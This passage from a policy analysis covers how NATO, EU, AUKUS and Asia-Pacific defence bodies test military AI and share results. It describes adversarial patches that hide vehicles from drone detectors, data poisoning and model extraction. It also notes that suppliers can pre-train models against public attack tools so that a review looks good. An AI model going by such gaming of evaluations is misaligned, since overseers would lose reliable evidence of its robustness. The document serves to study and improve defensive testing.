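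The board's main product was to be a certification standard. Work began in February 2023, and the board planned to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). It is a process standard, meaning it covers how a team works. A team could earn the certificate by recording its risks, keeping its data in order and naming the people responsible, and still deliver a detector that a printed patch defeats. The certificate would give an outside buyer evidence of good management, but little evidence of how the model behaves under attack.

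In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO called for an alliance-wide "landscape" for testing AI, built partly on the test centres of DIANA, its programme for young technology companies. It also acknowledged that it needed to better understand which testing services and skilled testers its members already had. The strategy relies on national facilities to do the testing.

For 2026, DIANA selected 150 companies and offered companies more than 200 test centres in 32 countries, according to NATO DIANA. Few of the centres are probably specialists in attacking AI. The Belgian entries in NATO's *DIANA Network* include a network for AI research, but also a centre for research on inflammation and one for plants. The UK has five sites, including the National Physical Laboratory, according to Counter Terror Business.

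DIANA's test centres are existing universities, laboratories and test ranges that joined through their national defence ministries (NATO). They are open to companies that DIANA has accepted, and those companies can apply for money to cover the fees, according to NATO DIANA's *Test Centres*. Because the developer is the customer, a defence ministry that received the test report would have to treat it as cautiously as any other evidence from a supplier.

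NATO's latest plans could make independent testing harder. Its January 2026 digital strategy calls for faster and wider use of AI in its services, and for common standards and interchangeable parts to reduce vendor lock-in (NATO, 2026). NATO's first choice is to take digital capabilities as services from industry or from its members. Outside testers can usually run only black-box attacks on a service, so NATO would have to negotiate deeper access for them in each contract.

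The same strategy proposes several measures of success, including how much AI improves operations and how well systems from different countries work together. None counts how many AI systems have survived an attack, but NATO says it will add more measures later.

According to public information, the allies mainly share principles, guidance and access to laboratories. They are probably more careful about sharing attacks and test results. If Germany gave Britain a pattern that hides a lorry from a German drone, Britain could check whether its own detectors had the same weakness, but more people would know how to hide from the German drone. Two close allies might accept that risk between themselves, but NATO's 32 members probably would not.

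Sharing test results would save less work than it might seem, because JSP 936 still makes British users responsible for checking that an ally's AI meets UK policy. A German test report would help them most if it gave enough detail for British testers to repeat some of the tests.

### European money for robust AI

EU institutions are less directly involved in testing. The EU's AI Act requires checks on high-risk systems but exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The German ministry's lawyers point out that the exemption depends on what the AI is for, so a defence ministry's systems are not automatically exempt. A tool for choosing job applicants might therefore face the Act's checks, while a targeting system in the same ministry faced only the ministry's own rules.

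The European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments run joint projects, also issues guidance and leaves testing to national authorities and the companies they hire.

The EU's largest contribution is the European Defence Fund, which funds joint research by companies and laboratories from several countries. It gave about €1.07 billion to 57 projects in its 2025 round, according to Fiott (2026), who finds that France, Italy, Germany and Spain dominate. Smaller countries are becoming more active, and these projects may be the easiest way for a country without an AMIAD or a Cyberagentur to build some expertise.

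One of them is FaRADAI (Frugal and Robust AI for Defence Advanced Intelligence). According to Tena's paper of the same name, CERTH, a Greek public research centre, leads the project, with partners that include companies and institutes from Bulgaria and Lithuania. The Spanish defence company Indra and the French simulation company OKTAL-SE also take part. The project was due to last 42 months.

The partners want AI that can learn from very little data. The European Defence Fund's *FaRADAI* (2022) describes systems that adapt to their surroundings and their users' guidance, at a reasonable cost and without help from expert developers. Armed forces need this because they have few pictures of rare or new enemy equipment and can't send a programmer to every unit.

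It would also make testing harder, as rapid retraining does with ANVIL. If a soldier in the field can teach a drone to recognise a new vehicle, the drone will fly the next morning with a model that no tester has seen. An enemy who knew about the feature could also try to mislead the soldier with decoys.

Indra's *FaRADAI* describes the project as a research basis for technology that industry could adopt in future systems. This is very different from a service that attacks a ministry's models on request. Even if FaRADAI produces more robust methods, each country will still need to test the products that companies build with them.

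### What Britain can join

British organisations can't receive money from the European Defence Fund, which funds only bodies in EU and associated countries. The European Commission's *European Defence Fund* (2025) reports that participants in the 2024 round came from the EU and Norway. Only members of the European Economic Area can become associated, so Britain could not join without a change in the law. A British firm can work with a funded project, but it has to pay its own costs and the partners must protect sensitive information from it. A small testing company would rarely find that worthwhile.

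A company based in the EU but controlled from outside it can get funding only if the country where it is based approves guarantees about security and control, so opening an office in Paris would not be enough. The same rule would apply to a French testing firm after a British or American takeover, and the buyer may lose access to part of the firm's income. The UK's own research schemes do not clearly impose a similar restriction on foreign ownership.

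Britain is a full member of NATO's schemes. A British testing company can apply to DIANA, and companies from other allied countries can ask to use the British centres. More sensitive work, such as attacking a detector that British and German units both plan to use, would need a separate agreement between the two defence ministries. The agreement would have to settle who may see the model, who owns the attack and whether either country can pass the results to a contractor.

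## Australia, Canada and Asian allies, and testing shared through AUKUS

Britain already exchanges military AI with Australia and the United States under AUKUS, a security partnership best known for the plan to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Its second part, Pillar II, covers advanced technologies such as AI. Canada and Japan are US allies outside AUKUS, and Singapore is a close US partner without an alliance treaty. Australia, Canada, Japan and Singapore do not appear to have published any defence contract that pays a company to attack a military AI model. Government staff do most of the testing that these four countries have made public.

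### Government laboratories in Australia and Canada

Australia's Department of Defence set up its Defence AI Centre in July 2024. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Supporting decision advantage with the Defence AI Centre*, a central hub coordinates the work while military and corporate teams develop and run their own AI. In its first year the centre supported a register of the department's AI, a profile of standards, and training for senior leaders accountable for AI. The commission doesn't mention testing, so the centre seems to do more policy work than testing. Its register should help testers identify models that need adversarial testing, though each team still has to find the testers.

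The Defence Science and Technology Group, Australia's counterpart to Dstl, is the most likely state tester and has taken part in AUKUS drone trials. CSIRO's *Criticality of Sovereign AI Capability for Australian Defence* describes joint work with defence scientists on Australian algorithms and on "critical evaluation and customisation of imported solutions". CSIRO is the national science agency, so the people examining a foreign product would have no stake in selling it. However, CSIRO presents this work as research expertise, not as a service that a project team can order.

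Australian Defence also funds university research. Templeton (2026), in *UNSW Sydney lands $3m Defence project to build next-gen AI*, reports an award of A$3,220,633 (roughly £1.6 million) for secure AI that can handle rapidly changing environments. That is about twice the confirmed British spending on attacking AI, but the award funds development, and others will then have to do the adversarial testing.

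In 2022, Canada's military laboratory, Defence Research and Development Canada (DRDC), had 1,300 employees, seven research centres and an annual budget of C$397 million. Its AI work, which began in 2000, includes vessel tracking, cyber defence and a tool for redacting documents, according to Defence Stories' *The future is now at DRDC* (2026).

The fullest public account of a DRDC evaluation concerns ship maintenance. Canada's Department of National Defence (2024), in *The Department of National Defence and Canadian Armed Forces Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, describes how researchers trained neural networks to spot anomalies linked to failures in three years of sensor data from four ship systems. They used maintenance logs and deficiency reports to confirm when the failures had happened. The networks could predict the need for repairs up to a week ahead 75% of the time. The department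 acknowledges false alarms but doesn't say how many there were, so readers can't work out how often a warning was correct. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 ship-weeks come before a failure. A model that catches 75% of them gives 15 correct warnings. If it also raises an alarm in 5% of the other 980 ship-weeks, it gives 49 false warnings, and fewer than one warning in four is correct.

This test measured ordinary accuracy, which is reasonable for an engine that no enemy can reach. The strategy gives much less detail about who would attack a detector on a drone. In 2024 each Canadian command was handling AI on its own, with significant expertise in some places and little in others. The department planned a central AI centre and wanted the forces to be "AI enabled" by 2030.

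Canada's main source of money for outside ideas is Innovation for Defence Excellence and Security (IDEaS), which has C$1.6 billion over 20 years. One of its 2026 competitions, CanadaBuys' *Reliable AI Sensor Fusion for Real-World Missions*, was for software that enforces secrecy rules while it combines data from several sensors, although its title suggests a search for robust AI. The competition offered up to C$250,000 for six months of early research and up to C$5 million for mature products, and the department said it wanted technology under Canadian control.

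The department would not supply any data, not even synthetic data. Without that data, a firm can probably still build software that sorts documents by classification, but a firm attacking a military detector would have to guess which vehicles and cameras to design its adversarial patches for.

Firms funded by IDEaS face the same gap after the research ends as small British firms do. In The Logic's *National Defence's IDEaS program nurtures military tech that the military doesn't buy*, a department spokesperson said that no product from the programme had reached mass adoption, though some were close.

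### Three testing firms and their civil customers

Mileva Security Labs, TrojAI and Resaro all sell the skills that an armed force would need, but their confirmed government work is civil.

Mileva is a small Canberra company founded by Harriet Farlow. HerCanberra's *How this Canberra female-led firm beat big consulting* reports that Mileva beat much larger competitors to win what the article calls Australia's first dedicated AI security contract. With a partner, Malware Security, it set out to write a security framework and risk guidance for the Australian Bureau of Statistics. This is advice on how to protect AI, and the work may not have involved attacking any AI systems. The article describes the work as the first of its kind in government "outside of national security", so Defence may already have bought something similar without announcing it.

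Farlow and Banfield, in *The Case for Including AI Security in the 2030 Cyber Security Strategy*, argued that the Australian government should treat AI security as an extension of cyber security. A defence buyer could then order adversarial tests of AI through the contracts it already uses to test networks. The risk is that a team skilled at breaking into servers may have no experience with physical tests of AI, such as photographing a printed adversarial pattern from a drone.

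TrojAI, of Saint John, New Brunswick, sells software that tests AI models for weaknesses. The Government of Canada's *Contract Details* lists a contract with TrojAI worth C$997,646.56, which ran from June 2024 to June 2025. The client was the innovation ministry, not National Defence, and TrojAI was the only bidder.

The contract probably paid for a trial of TrojAI's product. Innovative Solutions Canada, a federal programme that buys new technology for departments to try, lists the company's platform under "Standard" rather than its separate "Military" heading. The listing expires on 21 June 2027, exactly three years after the contract began. The listing covers attacks on vision and language models, including poisoned training data, altered inputs and attempts to copy a model. It does not show which department tried the platform or which models, if any, officials tested with it.

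National Defence could still use this listing. Until it expires, federal departments can order further trials of up to 12 months at their own expense, but the paperwork must arrive at least 35 business days before expiry, by about the end of April. The register records no intellectual property terms for the first contract, and the programme negotiates later trials on the same terms and prices. A defence team might therefore find it hard to add the right to keep the attack code or rerun it with another firm.

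TrojAI had both Canadian and foreign early investors. According to Huddle's *Saint John Security Startup Snags $3-Million Investment*, Flying Fish Ventures, a Seattle firm, and a fund from Atlantic Canada jointly led its first large funding round. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* also lists C$500,000 in repayable funding for sales and marketing, and a Government of Canada entry for the National Research Council lists C$100,000 for research and development. Such funding would not normally give Ottawa a vote on an offer to buy the company.

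Resaro comes closest to defence. IMDA, Singapore's communications and media regulator, lists it as an independent assurer of "dual-use" AI (AI with civil and military uses). Cap Vista's *Tech Highlights* describes a Resaro platform that creates deepfakes, or convincing fake recordings and images, so that defence users can test their detection software. Cap Vista is the investment arm of Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA), so it has an interest in promoting such products.

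Testers of deepfake detectors often struggle to find fakes that the detector has never seen and to know for certain which recordings are false. A platform like this solves both problems by letting testers make the fakes themselves. The test also needs genuine recordings made in the same way, because otherwise a detector that labels everything false would get a perfect score. Resaro's platform can run on a customer's own computers with no outside connection, which would let a ministry use secret recordings.

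Resaro appears to have no public contract with DSTA. Its clearest government agreement is with HTX, the science agency for Singapore's police and other home affairs services. Resaro (2026) says that the two signed it on 29 April 2026 after working together since 2022. DSTA's *Tapping technology and partnerships to navigate an uncertain tomorrow* shows that one of Resaro's chiefs, April Chin, spoke to students at a DSTA summit, but this is evidence only that the two organisations know each other.

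Janes reports that Singapore relies partly on DSTA's own engineers for its military equipment, and that they work inside units at home and on exercises overseas. They can test a prototype with the people who will use it and change it quickly. Working this closely is less useful for adversarial testing, which requires a tester who did not help build the system.

Resaro, Singapore's best-known AI tester, also has headquarters in Germany. It has a programme with TUM Venture Labs, a Munich startup centre, to stress-test products from European defence startups. Resaro therefore depends partly on another country's laws and customers. The programme also creates a conflict of interest like Advai's. If Resaro helps a startup prepare its product for a ministry, the ministry should hire another company for the acceptance test.

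### Japan's reviews of its own projects

Japan's government has published no comparable contract with a testing firm, but its rules on who reviews military AI are unusually detailed. Defence minister Gen Nakatani announced them on 6 June 2025 (Japan Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025*, 2025). The ministry's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) contains the rules. They apply to research and development projects, so a finished product the ministry buys from abroad would seem to fall outside them.

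Officials first sort each project by what the AI can affect. If its output has no influence on anything with destructive power, the project is low-risk and the office running it does its own assessment. Every other project goes through a legal and policy review before it starts. The ministry cancels those that fail, for example because the weapon would kill without any human involvement. Projects that pass count as high-risk and face technical reviews before they begin, before design approval, before testing and before operational use.

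This sorting would miss some systems that an enemy has good reason to attack. A reconnaissance drone that reports vehicles to a headquarters but has no link to a weapon might count as low-risk. Only the project office would then have checked the drone's robustness, yet soldiers could die if a printed pattern hid a column of lorries from it.

Ministry staff with knowledge of AI carry out the technical review of high-risk projects, and ask outside experts for opinions "as necessary". The review is separate from the project office, which is more than JSP 936 requires, but the reviewers still work for the organisation that wants the equipment. The Japan Times identifies this as a problem for objectivity, and adds that the rules will work only if companies disclose enough about data they regard as their intellectual property. Reviewers without access to a model can do little more than read the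 supplier's test report.

The Japanese ministry is more specific than the British one about methods of attack. In an appendix, it suggests tools from the US defence department's Responsible AI Toolkit, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, free software from IBM. A team can use it to generate attacks, measure how often they succeed and train a model to resist them. The toolbox covers altered inputs, poisoned training data, theft of a model through repeated queries, and attempts to discover what data the developers used.

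The appendix is only an example, so no project has to use the toolbox. Anyone can download the same attacks, so a supplier could train a model against them before the review. A good result could then be as misleading as an inflated security score in the AI Model Arena. Using American tools does help alliances, because Japanese and American testers can compare their results directly if they run the same attack with the same settings.

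Japan's cabinet also wants to avoid relying too heavily on particular countries or companies for AI, and to strengthen the country's AI Safety Institute considerably, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026). The institute could provide independent reviewers for the defence ministry, though the report does not mention such a plan.

### What the AUKUS partners tried together

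The best-documented joint work is between governments. In April 2023 the UK hosted the first AUKUS trial of AI and autonomy at Upavon, an airfield in Wiltshire. Drones from different countries worked as a swarm to detect and track military targets. Janes (2023) lists a Challenger 2 tank, an Eastern Bloc BMP OT-90 troop carrier and a Viking robot vehicle among the equipment involved. Australia's Department of Defence says the partners exchanged AI models between their drones and retrained models in flight (*AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial*, 2023).

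Running one country's model on another's drone is a real achievement, because the cameras, processors and software may all differ. But the department gives no detection rates and doesn't say that anyone tried to fool the drones. The trial is therefore good evidence that the partners can share AI, but it provides almost no evidence of how the shared AI would perform against an enemy.

By the end of that year, the exchange had extended to operational aircraft. Dstl (2023) reported that British algorithms had processed data aboard US maritime patrol aircraft for the first time, to help the three countries find submarines. Someone on the US side must have judged the British software good enough to put on board, but the public record does not show what evidence they asked for.

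The AUKUS partners held another drone trial in 2024. Dstl said that the partners would fit the technology to their own equipment "once proven", according to Janes' *AUKUS partners conduct AI-enabled UAV trials*. Dstl did not say who would have to prove it, or whether one country's proof would be enough for all three. These questions are becoming more pressing. Caithness Business' *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership* reports that the first of a set of new underwater systems should enter service by 2027.

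### The AI Passport

The UK has started work on the AI Passport, which could make these exchanges routine. Contracts Finder (2025) describes it as a common set of standards for the UK and its AUKUS partners that "will enable modular integration of AI onto Military Capabilities". A model that meets the standards should therefore fit into any partner's equipment with little extra work.

Dstl and DAIC paid Deloitte £180,000 for advice on the Passport between 4 August 2025 and 31 March 2026. At an assumed £1,000 a day, that would buy 180 days of work, or about one full-time consultant for the period. One person could compare existing standards and consult the three countries in that time, but could not also test whether the new standard works on real equipment.

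The work appears to have produced no public document. The standards may be finished and restricted, still in draft, or shelved.

The official description is about integration, but a model can meet an integration standard and still be unreliable. Suppose the standard sets the size of the images a detector receives and requires each answer to contain a label, a position and a confidence score. A British detector and an Australian one both comply. When the British model reports a confidence of 0.8, it is right 80% of the time, but the Australian model is right only 60% of the time at the same score. If the Australian model replaces the British one in a drone that reports every vehicle scored above 0.7, the drone will accept its answers, and users will get many more false alarms without any sign that something has changed.

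To prevent this, the Passport would need to include a test record as well as a technical specification. The record would identify the exact model, the conditions in which it works, the attacks testers tried and the results. A country relying on an ally's test record would also need confidence in the organisation that issued it.

### Accepting an ally's test result

By December 2024, 58 states, including Japan and the UK, had endorsed the general principles in the US-led Political Declaration on military AI. The declaration's measures, which Japan's Ministry of Defense lists in the guideline, include rigorous testing within "well-defined uses" and documents that "relevant defense personnel" can audit. The declaration is not legally binding, and that wording does not entitle one country's auditors to see another's evidence.

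Suppose Australia offers Britain a vehicle detector for drones, with a report that the detector found 408 of 440 vehicles (93%). Britain first has to check whether the Australian design domain matches its own. The totals below are invented.

| Conditions | Vehicles tested | Vehicles found | Recall | Share of expected British use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground in sun | 400 | 380 | 95% | 20% |
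| Woodland under cloud | 40 | 28 | 70% | 80% |

For Britain, the expected recall is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70%, which is 75%. That figure is uncertain because the woodland result comes from only 40 vehicles and has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. After weighting, Britain's true recall could be from about 64% to 86%. Britain could accept the open-ground result and run its own woodland trial, which would need about 320 vehicles to reduce the margin to five points.

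For the adversarial part of the report, Britain should look at the results under the worst set of conditions instead of a weighted average, and check that both countries assumed the same threat. For example, an Australian test with patches half a metre wide doesn't show how the system would perform for a British unit whose enemy could cover a whole roof.

The second requirement is access to the evidence. A test report covers only one version of a model, and the Upavon drones changed their models during a flight. The Australian testers should therefore supply a digital fingerprint (a short code that changes if anyone alters the model) of the file they tested. British testers will also need the raw counts, the images in which the detector failed and, if possible, the attack itself.

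They can then repeat only part of the test, provided that part is large enough. Suppose an Australian panel hid 20 of 200 vehicles (10%) and the same panel hides 9 of 50 in Britain (18%). The standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so chance could easily explain the gap of 8. If Britain tested 200 vehicles and the panel hid 36 (again 18%), the standard error would be about 3.5 points and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The testers would then have to find out whether the printing, the light or the model was different.

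If a company owns the model, Australia may have no right to share the model or its test records. The original purchase contract would have to allow Australia to share them with named allies and the contractors they use for testing.

The third requirement is that the countries have matching classification levels and are willing to release the material to each other. Canada's IDEaS competition shows how complicated this becomes, because the software it sought must track who may receive each piece of data, including limits that apply only to a particular coalition. Canada belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence group with the three AUKUS countries but not to AUKUS, so it could be cleared for an intelligence report and still have no right to an AUKUS test result.

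Two countries can avoid part of the problem if one tests the other's model without sharing the attack. For example, Britain could send its detector to an Australian government laboratory, which would test it against the laboratory's own secret patterns and report only the number of vehicles missed. Britain would learn how weak the detector was, but its developers would have little information to help them fix it. The countries could also divide the report into a short statement of the detector's limits for military units and an annex containing the attack for cleared testers. Even then, Dstl might not be allowed to pass the annex to a firm such as Advai, so it would need its own staff who could use it.

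Finally, Britain has to trust the tester. It would want to know whether the people who ran the test also built the model, who paid them and how hard they tried. A Japanese self-assessment of a low-risk project should count for less than a technical review of a high-risk one, even though both come from the same ministry. Accreditation may help by giving a foreign buyer some evidence from outside the testing company. Resaro, for example, says it is accredited as an AI tester by Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. But that is a civil scheme, so it has the same limits for defence work as the certificate planned in Britain.

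DARPA, the US military's research agency, is looking for techniques and tools to improve the red teams that attack AI in operational exercises, through a 24-month programme called SABER. If the programme succeeds, American reports could come from teams with known methods, and allies could judge those reports more easily.

Allies could also assess their testing laboratories by giving each one the same set of models with planted weaknesses and scoring it on how many it finds. Laboratories that found more would earn more trust. The models would contain no secrets, so Canada, Japan and Singapore could take part alongside the AUKUS countries. A private firm's score should lapse if the firm is sold or its main specialists leave, because different people would produce its next report.
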